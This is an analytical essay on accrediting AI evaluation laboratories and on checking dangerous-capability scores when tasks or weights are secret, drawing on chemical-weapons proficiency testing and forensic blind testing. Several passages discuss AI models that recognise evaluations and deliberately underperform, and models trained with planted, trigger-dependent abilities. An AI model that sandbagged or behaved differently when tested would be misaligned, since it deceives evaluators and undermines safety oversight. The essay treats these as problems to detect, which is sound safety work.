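Common Criteria evaluators face a problem closer to elicitation, because they also try to break into the product and may fail because they lack skill. Using the ISO/IEC 18045 methodology, they rate an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. They can then conclude that a product resists attackers up to a certain rating, which is a weaker claim than saying it is secure. Fenwick could qualify a low score in the same way, by stating how many days of skilled work and how much computing power its evaluators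 used without managing to raise it.

To test a laboratory's competence, NVLAP examines its staff before the assessors' visit and questions them during it. For some types of test, the laboratory also receives a specially designed product with one or more faults, and must find them and identify the requirements that the product fails. The product remains confidential, and using it for anything other than the test can put the laboratory's accreditation at risk. After accreditation, NVLAP treats every report that the laboratory submits for validation as a continuing proficiency test.

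An accreditation body could prepare a similar exercise for AI laboratories. It might give Fenwick a complete evaluation with planted faults: the harness cuts off long outputs, one answer has leaked into a task, and someone has restarted a few failed attempts. The body would then know what Fenwick should find. The exercise would test how well Fenwick checks its work, but not how well it elicits a model's best performance.

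NVLAP may suspend or revoke accreditation if a laboratory submits deficient reports, leaves faults uncorrected, loses key technical staff or submits too few reports to stay in practice. If NVLAP suspends or revokes a laboratory's accreditation for testing cryptographic algorithms, the laboratory also loses its accreditation for testing whole modules, which depends on the first. The rules on staffing and minimum reports would be hard on small AI laboratories. Fenwick has nine staff, so a single resignation could lead to suspension. It also needs developers' permission to test their models, so developers could end its accreditation by refusing it work.

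### Chemical samples with known contents

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects samples during inspections and after alleged attacks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, at least two designated laboratories must analyse any sample sent off-site. A wrong result could lead to a false accusation against a government or let an attacker escape blame.

A laboratory first needs accreditation for this work under ISO/IEC 17025 or an equivalent standard, with a scope that covers chemical warfare agents. The OPCW then designates the laboratory if it has taken at least three of the last five official proficiency tests and done well in its last three. The Dutch accreditation body has also accredited the OPCW's own laboratory to organise proficiency tests. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a body similarly decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and check that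 they continue to qualify.

The OPCW runs two tests a year on environmental samples, with the help of two laboratories. For the 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the results. Scientists at Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, helped prepare the 56th test. Preparation involved months of quality checks, according to Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

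In the 58th test, participants had to identify seven chemicals in the samples. None was a chemical weapon, but one was thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas breaks down in water. Participants therefore needed the skills for a real investigation, and the organiser did not have to ship mustard gas internationally. Designers of AI tasks could look for similar substitutes that require the same skills as a dangerous task without containing its most dangerous content.

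Under OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), a laboratory learns the test's purpose and scenario when the samples arrive and has 15 days to report. It must identify each chemical by at least two techniques that agree and attach all the supporting data. It gains a point for each correct identification and loses one for each chemical it misses. If it reports any chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there, it fails the whole test.

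In its results for the 58th test, the OPCW (2026) gave the 25 regular participants 12 A's, eight B's, three C's and two D's. An A required reporting all seven chemicals with sufficient data, and a B required six. The Hungarian laboratory reported all seven but received a D because its data were not sufficient for any of them. The comments on the 25 laboratories' results account for 28 cases in which a chemical was not scored. The laboratory did not report the chemical in five of these cases and reported it without sufficient evidence in the other 23.

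An AI accreditation scheme could adopt this rule with little change, giving laboratories credit for a score only if their transcripts, settings and grading decisions supported it. At present, an evaluator can publish a correct score with a poor evidence trail without penalty.

According to *Designated Laboratories*, the OPCW does not disclose which laboratories contribute to which activities, and all of them work under strict confidentiality agreements. Yet it publishes each laboratory's proficiency ratings by name. NVLAP's handbook, by contrast, provides only for reporting proficiency results to the laboratory. A public register of AI laboratories' ratings would help readers who may never see the transcripts from a confidential evaluation.

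The published results don't clearly show whether laboratories have improved. In the sixth test, three of the 24 participants named false or irrelevant chemicals and a fourth sent no report (OPCW, 2000). None of the other 20 identified every chemical with the required data. In the 58th test, 12 of 25 participants did, but the samples differed, so the later test may have been easier.

### How a laboratory loses its designation

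A designated laboratory must have three A's, or two A's and a B, in its three most recent tests. If it falls short, the OPCW may suspend it or withdraw its designation. In either case, the laboratory stops receiving real samples. It must also explain any error and describe its remedy before it can enter another test.

OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, of which four were under temporary suspension in March 2026. The ratings of exactly four fall short of the rule:

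| Laboratory | 2023 | 56th test (2024) | 57th test (2025) | 58th test (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Institute of Chemical Technology | A | C | C | B |
| Chemical School, Japan Ground Self-Defense Force | A | C | C | B |
| CBRN Area Control Centre, Poland | A | A | C | No rating |
| CBRN defence research centre, Romania | B | D | C | B |

A grade of C counts against a laboratory until it has taken three more tests, about a year and a half at two tests a year. The Indian and Japanese laboratories would need A's in their next two tests to meet the rule again. All four laboratories had met ISO/IEC 17025 to be designated, so accreditation alone did not guarantee continued good performance.

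If four AI laboratories lost their status for 18 months, developers might struggle to find replacements because the field is so small. An 18-month record would also span several generations of models. Accreditation bodies for AI might do better with shorter, more frequent tests, although these would demand more of laboratories. The OPCW called its own mandatory tests "a significant burden" on laboratories analysing real samples, and since 2015 it has allowed some exceptions to the yearly requirement.

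New kinds of test also take a long time to establish. The OPCW began exercises on biological toxins in 2016. After seven exercises and one trial test, the OPCW (2026) described a test on the poison ricin as only the second trial towards an official scheme. The OPCW already had an established programme for other chemicals, whereas an organiser of AI proficiency tests would have no such programme to build on.

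The OPCW's marking rules treat a false positive as the worst error, which makes sense when it could implicate a country in a chemical attack. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, missing a real ability may be worse, because the developer may then release the model without adequate safeguards. An AI scheme should therefore penalise missed abilities more heavily than the OPCW penalises missed chemicals. It would still need a severe penalty for reporting abilities the model lacks, or laboratories could pass by counting every doubtful transcript as a success.

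Even these proficiency tests are easier than real work, because participants know which container holds the test sample and which holds the blank. A designated laboratory that receives real material gets the sample, a control and a blank in three unlabelled containers, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*. Participants also know that they are being tested, a problem that forensic scientists have studied more closely.

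### Bullets, open tests and blind tests

Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. Accredited laboratories must give their examiners regular proficiency tests, which they usually buy from a commercial provider, and examiners cite the results in court as evidence of their skill. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that usually 1% or fewer of the answers are wrong in firearms tests from Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a major provider.

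A 2023 CTS test gave a very different result. About 280 examiners compared four bullets with one fired from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. One came from an obviously different type of gun, and nearly everyone ruled it out. The other three came from a single gun similar to the known one, and 161 of the 840 answers about them (19.2%) wrongly claimed a match. Nearly half of those answers were "inconclusive", so 37% of the definite answers were wrong.

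The main professional association of firearms examiners concluded that the errors were real and not the result of swapped samples. Some examiners had relied on irrelevant information, and some had guessed because they misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive answers. Scurich and Albright argue that the design of the tests is also at fault, because the usual tests are so easy that they do not separate good examiners from poor ones. The president of CTS had acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. The same pressure could arise in AI if laboratories chose and paid the organisation that tests them, whereas OPCW laboratories cannot choose an easier test.

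In the 2023 test, "inconclusive" was also the most common answer for all three difficult bullets, although none of them matched. Taking the most common answer as correct would have penalised examiners who correctly ruled out a match, much as it would penalise the fictional laboratory Dunmore for eliciting more than its peers.

All of these examiners knew they were being tested, and people may work more carefully when they know this. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore began blind testing in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme, which covers six areas of the center's work and runs in addition to the annual tests required for accreditation.

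To make mock cases for the firearms section, staff from a separate quality division fire guns that the police are about to destroy or guns from the laboratory's own collection. They mark some bullets with ultraviolet ink so they can later tell which gun fired them, and package the items like an ordinary police submission. The target is one mock case a month, or about 5% of the section's normal output. Because each case goes through the usual process, it also tests how the laboratory receives evidence, checks conclusions and writes reports.

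*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 mock cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners made no false matches or false eliminations in the 529 comparisons where the right answer was a match or an elimination, but they called 225 of those comparisons (43%) inconclusive. The published figure is 40.3% because its total also includes 29 unsuitable or insufficient items. When different guns had fired the items, 74% of the answers were inconclusive.

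The blind tests showed how often examiners could not decide, but did not uncover a hidden rate of false matches. Ordinary open tests are poor at showing how often examiners cannot decide because they include few items that call for an inconclusive answer. Houston counted inconclusive answers as satisfactory if they were technically sound, and some of the items were deliberately of poor quality. The policy is reasonable, but an examiner who called everything inconclusive would never make a recorded error. An AI proficiency test would need to limit how often a laboratory could answer that the evidence was insufficient.

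Comparing Houston's record directly with the 2023 test does not show the effect of blinding, because two Houston examiners had to agree on each conclusion and the items were different. Houston's examiners were also more cautious, answering "inconclusive" in 59 of 72 comparisons of bullets from different guns. They gave a definite answer in only 37 comparisons of items from different guns. They made no errors in those 37, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 8%, even if every answer were independent.

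*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, argues that the blind testing programme will eventually provide an error rate for each discipline as the laboratory practises it. This may be easier in fields with more comparisons. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre, reports that the fingerprint section received 376 prints in 144 mock cases over two years. An AI laboratory that did a few large jobs a year could not collect enough blind cases on its own to estimate an error rate, so several laboratories would have to pool their results.

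Forensic laboratories also have a second examiner check the first one's conclusion. In 2024, three examiners in Rhode Island agreed that two items matched, although the type of gun ruled out a match. Scurich and Albright warn that a check reinforces errors when the second examiner knows the first one's answer, so they want checks to be blind. When a second AI laboratory re-scores transcripts, it should likewise record its decisions before it sees the original scores.

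### Preparing a model with a known ability

Chemists who prepare a proficiency sample know what is in it, and Houston's quality division knows which gun fired each bullet. But a new AI model's abilities emerge from training, and even its developer can only estimate them by testing.

An organiser could get around this by planting an ability in a model. Suppose it trains an open-weight model to solve an invented cipher, but only when the request includes a particular kind of hint. The model then solves 80% of the problems with the hint and almost none without it. Each laboratory receives the problems, along with the altered and original models under neutral names, and has a week to find out what each model can do. A laboratory that gets close to 80% on the altered model has shown some skill at elicitation, while one that reports the ability in the original has probably made a mistake, such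 as accepting wrong answers.

The cipher would be harmless, so the organiser could send the models to every participant. But a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that emerges in ordinary training. Laboratories might also learn to search for the kind of hint the organiser tends to use. A good result would therefore be evidence that a laboratory is competent at elicitation, but would not prove that it could find the upper limit of a new model's ability to attack computers.

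Blind testing would be harder to arrange. Houston's quality division can disguise a mock case as a police submission, but a convincing request to evaluate a model would have to come from a developer. A regulator could ask a developer to submit an altered older model as if it were new. The laboratory might still recognise it as a test. In one count of 901 completed mock cases at Houston, forensic analysts had recognised 51 as tests.

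Hiding the test from the laboratory would also solve only part of the problem, because an AI model may notice that it is being evaluated and deliberately perform worse. The marks on a bullet and the way thiodiglycol breaks down do not change when the sample is part of a proficiency test.

To include this behaviour in the planted ability, the organiser could train the model to solve 80% of the cipher problems in realistic requests but only 10% when the wording suggests a test. A laboratory that reported 10% would have measured performance under test conditions accurately but missed that the model could solve 80%. Such a test would show accreditation bodies which laboratories can detect deliberate underperformance, at least of the kind the organiser knows how to create.

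## Reproducing a result when tasks or models cannot be shared

An exercise with a planted ability can show whether a laboratory is good at elicitation, but not whether its score for a particular unreleased model was right. To check that score, a second laboratory has to repeat part of the evaluation, even though the tasks, the model or both may be secret. Below, laboratory A holds the tasks and reported the original score, and laboratory B has to check it.

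Most proposals for secure outside testing protect only the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that privacy has to run both ways. Let *P*_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*_M what it needs from the evaluator, and let *P*_E and *R*_E be the same for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when each side needs something that the other wants to hide:

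*P*_M ∩ *R*_E ≠ ∅ and *P*_E ∩ *R*_M ≠ ∅

For example, an evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, and the developer may need assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits. The developer can get that assurance most easily by watching the evaluator's requests, but this reveals the tasks.

Hiding the method from the developer limits how much the developer can help. After ARC (now METR) audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped more if it had known more about ARC's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can instead tell the evaluator more about the model, even if the evaluator then spends time rediscovering things the developer already knows. They also suggest accrediting evaluators, so that the public has some reason to trust tests it cannot see.

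### Secret tasks, available model

If the model has open weights, the tasks never have to leave laboratory A. B can repeat the test on A's premises:

1. Before anyone runs the model, A publishes a hash of its tasks, grader and scoring rule.
2. B brings its own computer, downloads the weights and checks that their hash matches the developer's.
3. B picks tasks at random, confirms that they belong to the published set and runs them.
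4. B takes away the scores and its notes on any faults. The tasks, transcripts and disks stay behind.

B's test is a re-run if it uses A's harness, and an independent re-implementation if B brings its own harness and grader. The re-implementation is worth the extra work. B could also just watch A's staff repeat the test, but that would show little more than that A follows its written method.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) lists controls that other industries use for such visits, including escorts, staff screening, document review rooms and accounts that expire. The paper discusses them for developers' premises, but they would also work at A's. A still has to trust B's visitors, who will remember some of the tasks, and readers have to trust that the two laboratories are not covering for each other.

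The hash in the first step stops A from replacing tasks after it has seen the score. A should add a long random string to each file before hashing it, or an outsider could guess a short answer key and check the guess against the hash. Ten questions with four options each have only about a million possible keys. A can also hash each task separately and then hash the hashes in pairs until one remains, a structure called a Merkle tree. B can then check one task against the published hash without seeing the rest. If A had changed 10% of its tasks, a random check of 20 would expose the change about 88% of the time, though it would not show whether the tasks were any good.

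A closed model is also "available" if anyone can buy access to it, but the company that runs it receives every task. Bucknall and colleagues report that this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI test, not the fully private one. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain their data. It is unclear whether evaluators get that promise or could verify that the developer kept it.

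An organiser with a large secret pool can instead split it at random between the laboratories. A leak at one laboratory then spoils only half the pool, and a later model that does much better on one half suggests where the leak was. Everyone still has to trust the organiser, who has seen the whole pool. B's score comes from tasks that A never used, so this is close to the most demanding level of reproduction, although the same people wrote both halves. But with 150 tasks in each half, one attempt at each and a pass rate near 50%, the two scores could differ by up to about 11 points by chance. If the organiser also gave both laboratories the same 50 tasks, it could compare their results more directly.

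A public sibling set lets B check A's result without seeing any secret task. A writes harmless tasks to the same specification as the secret ones, publishes them and scores ten open-weight models on both sets. Suppose a straight line then predicts the secret score from the public one with a typical error of 4 points. B runs the public set on the model in question and predicts its secret score, with a 95% range of about ±10 points at best. This would catch a large error by A, but not a difference of 5 points. B also has to trust A's calibration, which fails once developers train on the public set, because the public score then rises without the secret one.

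### Secret model, shareable tasks

When A can give B the tasks, under contract if necessary, B still needs access to the model. The developer can offer B the same remote access that it gave A. B should receive the same version with the same safeguards switched off, use its own harness, and submit its score to a third party before it learns A's. This arrangement allows any of the four levels of reproduction, including a test with new tasks.

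Readers then have to trust that the developer served both laboratories the same model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can serve something cheaper under the same name, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, reducing the reasoning effort or returning a stored answer to a similar request. A developer has little need to save money during a safety test, but it might substitute a weaker model because that model would look safer.

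Time is another obstacle. If A and B tested one after the other for 20 business days each, testing would take eight weeks. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The laboratories should therefore work in parallel where they can, and the developer should keep the tested version available after newer ones replace it. Charnock and colleagues say such stable access is important for replication and prevents developers from reporting only favourable runs.

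If the developer will not open the model again, B can re-score A's transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. Because the transcripts are the client's information, the contract has to allow A to share them. A records a hash of all the transcripts when the test ends. B draws a random sample, grades it before seeing A's decisions and then discusses the differences with A. If A's grader misjudges 5% of responses, a sample of 100 has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one error. B still depends on A for complete transcripts and on the developer for the identity of the model.

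Both laboratories can also run the same frozen open-weight model on the same tasks before A tests the secret one. They agree on an acceptable difference beforehand and submit their scores separately. If the scores are too far apart, they look for the cause before A starts its few days with the secret model. This reproduces A's method but not its score on the secret model. Readers have to assume that laboratories that agree on a weaker model would also agree on a stronger one.

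### Proving an answer without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its weights. In outline:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. It runs the model on B's tasks and records the intermediate results of the calculation.
3. It commits to those results as well. A public formula turns this second commitment into unpredictable checks, so the developer cannot prepare for them.
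4. It answers the checks with masked values. If any step of the calculation were wrong, the answers would almost certainly contradict one another.
5. B verifies the proof on its own computer and grades the model's answers.

Such proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested *zkLLM*, an earlier system, and measured 388 seconds for one inference. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a much faster system and describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which works on a far larger model.

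| System | Model | Reported speed or cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion parameters) | About 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds for one proof that checks samples of the calculation | Intended, but not yet proven for this version |

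Suppose A's test produces 1,000 responses of about 1,000 tokens each. At these rates, FlashProve would take under three hours on one chip. Sable would take about 26 hours and cost $64 if each response needed its own proof. That is affordable for short biology questions. Proving a single 10-million-token attempt by a cyber agent would take about 25 hours at FlashProve's rate. But FlashProve was measured on windows of 1,024 tokens and Sable on windows of at most 16,384, so neither has been shown to handle such an attempt.

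The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one that users get. Ordinary inference rounds numbers in ways that vary with the hardware, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only integers. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Sable's versions of two other models scored within 2 points of the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, so the effect on a pass rate may be small. Song avoids the substitution by checking random samples of the ordinary calculation. But with the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the calculation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the calculation would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

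For an evaluation, B should also ask how the proof handles randomness, because a developer could generate several answers to each task and submit the weakest. Sable prevents this by fixing the random seed as part of what it proves. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and by default each of its proofs checks only one token. However, Sable does not hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. No system in the table yet both hides a large model's weights and fully checks sampling.

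A valid proof confirms that A's recorded run took place as described. It adds no new run, so it provides no evidence about variation between runs or laboratories. The developer also has to see the tasks to produce the proof, so this method does not work when the tasks must stay secret from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues found the same limitation in two earlier proposals for zero-knowledge audits, both of which let the developer see the whole audit.

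### Secret tasks and a secret model

Evaluators now usually send their tasks to the developer's service and hope that nobody records them. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic method that could guarantee that the tasks go unrecorded. One alternative is to use a neutral operator, such as a government institute with secure computers. The developer gives the operator the weights and A gives it the tasks, and neither sees the other's material. The operator runs the test and reports the score to both. B's staff can then repeat the test there with their own harness, which makes the repeat an independent re-implementation.

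France set a partial precedent when it let the UK institute run its internal cyber benchmark, although the model in that exercise had open weights. Developers may refuse to hand over unreleased weights, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that the arrangement could be politically difficult because developers would give up some control. Everyone would also have to trust the operator's security and impartiality.

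A secure enclave replaces part of that trust with hardware. It is an isolated area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the operating system cannot read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one as follows:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a report that identifies both.
2. The developer and A check the report. Each then encrypts its own material, the weights or the tasks and grader, so that only this enclave can read it.
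3. The enclave hashes everything it receives, runs the tasks and calculates one overall score.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

B can confirm A's run by checking the signature, without seeing the tasks or the weights. To re-run the evaluation, B has to start a new enclave with the same material, and to re-implement it, B has to supply its own harness and grader.

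The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips (GPUs). It produced 1.84 tokens a second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model on a GPU without an enclave produced 202 tokens a second, at $0.12 per 100,000. The enclave setup therefore cost about 48 times as much per token. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7, which matches the cost of ordinary processors without the enclave. A's 1,000 responses would cost only $58 but take more than six days, longer than some evaluators have with a model.

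To fit the model into memory, Schnabl and colleagues also compressed its weights to 4 bits. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, partly because of the compression and partly because the context was shorter. The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two are equally capable. They expect enclaves on suitable GPUs to cut the overhead to about five times, but when they wrote, such enclaves could not span several GPUs, which the largest models require.

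Using an enclave also requires trusting several parties. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the strength of the chip's report depends on the type of enclave, an up-to-date list of approved software and the chip maker's signing system. Schnabl and colleagues expect memory encryption to stop physical attackers as well. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) disagrees because enclaves are not designed to resist someone with physical access, so users must also trust whoever houses the machine. It is safer for A to assume that physical access is a risk, which means its tasks would be less well protected in the developer's data centre than in a neutral one. Running the test on chips from several makers would make a false score harder to produce, but a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the secrets.

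In this design only one number leaves the enclave, which prevents a dishonest evaluator from smuggling out the weights along with the results. But it also prevents anyone from checking the transcripts for cheating. The grading program can partly remedy this by counting suspicious transcripts and including the count in the signed result. The signed result should also identify the system prompt, as *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes.

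### What access to ask for

Charnock and colleagues describe access in terms of what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells it and how much time it has. They combine these into three levels:

- AL1 lets the evaluator send requests and read the answers and reasoning, including with the safeguards off. The developer supplies basic information and allows at least 20 business days.
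- AL2 adds further training on the evaluator's own data, control over random sampling and the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. The developer also explains its own tests in detail.
- AL3 adds the model's internal activations, full internal reports and more than 20 business days.

The table applies these levels to the designs for reproduction. The right-hand column is an interpretation of what B would need.

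| Design | B's access to the model | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a test of an open-weight model at A | Public weights | Nothing more |
| Re-scoring transcripts | None | Consent, the settings and the model's reasoning |
| Testing through the developer's service | AL1 | A fixed version and the same settings as A had |
| Zero-knowledge proof | None | A commitment to the weights and a proof for each answer |
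| Neutral operator or enclave | AL1 | The weights, delivered to the operator or enclave |
| Looking for abilities that the model hides | AL2 or AL3 | Permission to train the model further or inspect its internals |

B could therefore repeat most tests with AL1 if it got the full 20 days. AL2 would still save time on multiple-choice tasks, because B could read the probability that the model assigns to each option instead of estimating it from repeated attempts.

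B could also compare its result with the developer's own, but evaluators often learn little about developers' results. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. B would learn more from the developer's score and method, as long as it received them after submitting its own result.

### Confirming a biology score

Suppose laboratory A has 200 biology tasks that are too hazardous to circulate. A developer wants to know whether its unreleased model would pass at least half of them, because it has promised extra safeguards at 50%. It won't send the weights to A or B, but it agrees to deliver them to a government institute, where both laboratories can work. (The figures are invented.)

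1. A publishes a hash of its tasks, grader and scoring rule. The developer publishes a hash of the weights and a description of the settings.
2. A and B test a frozen open-weight model on 100 harmless sibling tasks. They score it at 30% and 31%, well within the 5 points they had agreed to accept.
3. A tests the secret model with five attempts at each of the 200 tasks and reports 46%.
4. Two vetted members of B's staff draw 100 of the tasks at random and check them against the hash. They test the model on these tasks with their own harness and grader, again with five attempts at each, and score it at 53%. A's score on the same 100 tasks was 47%.

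If attempts at the same task have a variance of 0.09, as GPT-5's did on the hardest GAIA questions, each laboratory's average over 500 attempts has a standard error of √(0.09/500), or 1.3 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.9 points. A gap of 6 points is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

B next grades A's 500 transcripts for those tasks without seeing A's decisions. It accepts 25 responses that A's grader had rejected because they gave the right enzyme under another name. This raises A's score on the 100 tasks to 52%, and the remaining 1-point gap could easily be due to chance. The fault in A's grader had not shown up with the reference model because that model seldom got far enough to name the enzyme.

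After A corrects its grader and re-scores all 1,000 transcripts, its result rises from 46% to 51%. The 95% range for these 200 tasks is about 49% to 53%, so whether the developer must add safeguards depends on the decision rule it agreed with A beforehand. B has confirmed that the model can do about half of A's tasks, but not that the tasks measure danger.

If the developer refused to send its weights to the institute, A would have to test the model through the developer's service, and B could re-score the transcripts on A's premises. In this example, re-scoring would have caught the main error at a fraction of the cost, but it would not have revealed a poor harness. Both laboratories would also have to trust the developer not to keep the tasks.

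### When the model recognises the test

None of these designs solves the problem of a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. If B repeats A's tasks, it also repeats whatever let the model detect the test, so both laboratories may get the same false result.

Keeping tasks and scoring secret protects better against a developer preparing for a test than against a model recognising one. Bucknall and colleagues compare preparation by developers to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The cars' software detected official tests from signs such as steering wheel position and air pressure, and reduced emission controls the rest of the time. AI developers would not need such software, because they usually know when a test is taking place and control the model throughout. Secrecy gives them less to prepare for, but a model can still recognise an unfamiliar task as a test.

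B can investigate by rewriting half of the tasks as ordinary requests from a working biologist, keeping the difficulty the same, and comparing the scores. If the model did much better on the realistic versions, A's score would understate the danger. B could also search the model's reasoning, which AL1 allows, for remarks about being tested. Neither check is conclusive, because the rewritten tasks may still look artificial and a model may not mention its suspicion.

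Apollo Research (2026) argues that, because models can recognise tests, outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues report that methods using such access have helped to uncover harmful behaviour and possible deliberate underperformance in open models, but that outside evaluators had not yet tried them on closed ones. Deeper access also makes a model harder to keep secret, since someone who can read its internals may be able to reconstruct part of it. An enclave or neutral operator could run A's inspection program and release only its findings, but this would slow an investigation in which each question depends on the previous finding.

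### When the tested version is gone

Developers often keep changing a model until its release, so a longer test gives a better result, but for a version that fewer people will use. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that if an evaluation takes 20 business days, the released model may differ too much from the tested one.

B's result is ambiguous if only the newer version is available. If A measured 51% on the old version and B measures 58% on the new one, the extra 7 points could come from the new version or from B's better elicitation. To tell which, B needs to test both versions with the same harness, preferably in the same week. If B gets 52% on the old version and 58% on the new one, it has confirmed A's result and shown that the model has probably changed.

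This works only if the developer keeps the old version runnable, with its system prompt, filters and inference software. A regulator or contract could require the developer to keep that version for a fixed period and to publish a hash of the weights. Bucknall and colleagues note that even an arbitrary identifier can distinguish versions if evaluators have reason to trust it.

Enclaves could also link a score to the model in public use. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer runs the released model in an enclave too, and each answer comes with a signed statement that it came from the tested weights. Even slight retraining would break this link, so a developer who retrained the model every week would need a new test each time. Proof systems have a similar limitation, because each version needs a new commitment. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained,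 committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, for models of up to 13 billion. If the time scaled linearly, a model with 400 billion parameters would need 14 to 16 hours for every version.

Repeating the full evaluation for every update would be impractical. Instead, a developer could let A or B run a random sample of the secret tasks on the old and new versions through the neutral operator, and repeat the full evaluation if the scores differed by more than a preset limit. The limit should apply to the total change since the last full evaluation. Otherwise, ten updates that each add 2 points could raise a score from 40% to 60% without triggering another full evaluation.

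## Laws, accreditation proposals and the dispute over timing

A developer has little reason to keep an old version runnable, or to let a second laboratory repeat a test, unless a contract or law requires it. In 2026 several US states passed laws on outside evaluators of AI, and members of Congress introduced a bill. These texts contain a good deal about independence but very little about whether anyone else could repeat the evaluators' results. Kalkar and colleagues' summary of eight state and federal laws, bills and drafts does not mention an accreditation requirement or ISO/IEC 17025 for any of them.

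### Designation and registration in California

SB 813, which California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives IVOs legal status. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. In the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an AI auditor that the agency designates as having "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". Applicants must list the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use, and the agency must consider whether the applicants' staff have "sufficient technical expertise".

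The act does not require an applicant to validate those methods, state its measurement uncertainty or show that another laboratory could get the same result. Kalkar and colleagues quote SB 813 as demanding "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but that phrase is not in the enacted text. The act comes closest to requiring an evidence trail where it requires the agency to consider "failure to maintain adequate documentation" when writing its procedures for suspending an IVO.

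The agency could still choose to use ISO/IEC 17025. It must consider existing standards from standards-setting organisations and, where practicable, align its criteria with them. It should also avoid duplicate work by accepting assessments that meet substantially similar requirements. If Fenwick, the fictional nine-person laboratory, were accredited, the agency could perhaps use the accreditation body's assessment in place of part of its own.

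It is less clear whether Fenwick could become an IVO at all. The act defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered AI audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Fenwick instead measures how often a model breaks into servers. Under another clause, however, an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. The agency will have to reconcile the two provisions. An earlier version of the bill would have suited Fenwick better. It also counted an assessment under an "advanced safety standard" as a covered audit, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

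The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct covered AI audits. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes duties to give the agency specified information, avoid conflicts of interest and sign a statement that the audit followed the law, but it describes no test of competence. Auditors must display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, and customers could easily mistake it for a mark of quality.

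Some provisions became weaker as the bill progressed. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, another early draft required auditors to keep the documentation behind a result for at least ten years. The digest of the enacted law mentions no such rule. Without one, a laboratory checking an old audit would depend on whatever records the auditor had chosen to keep.

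### Compliance audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say it goes further than the California and New York laws on large developers because it requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act applies to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million.

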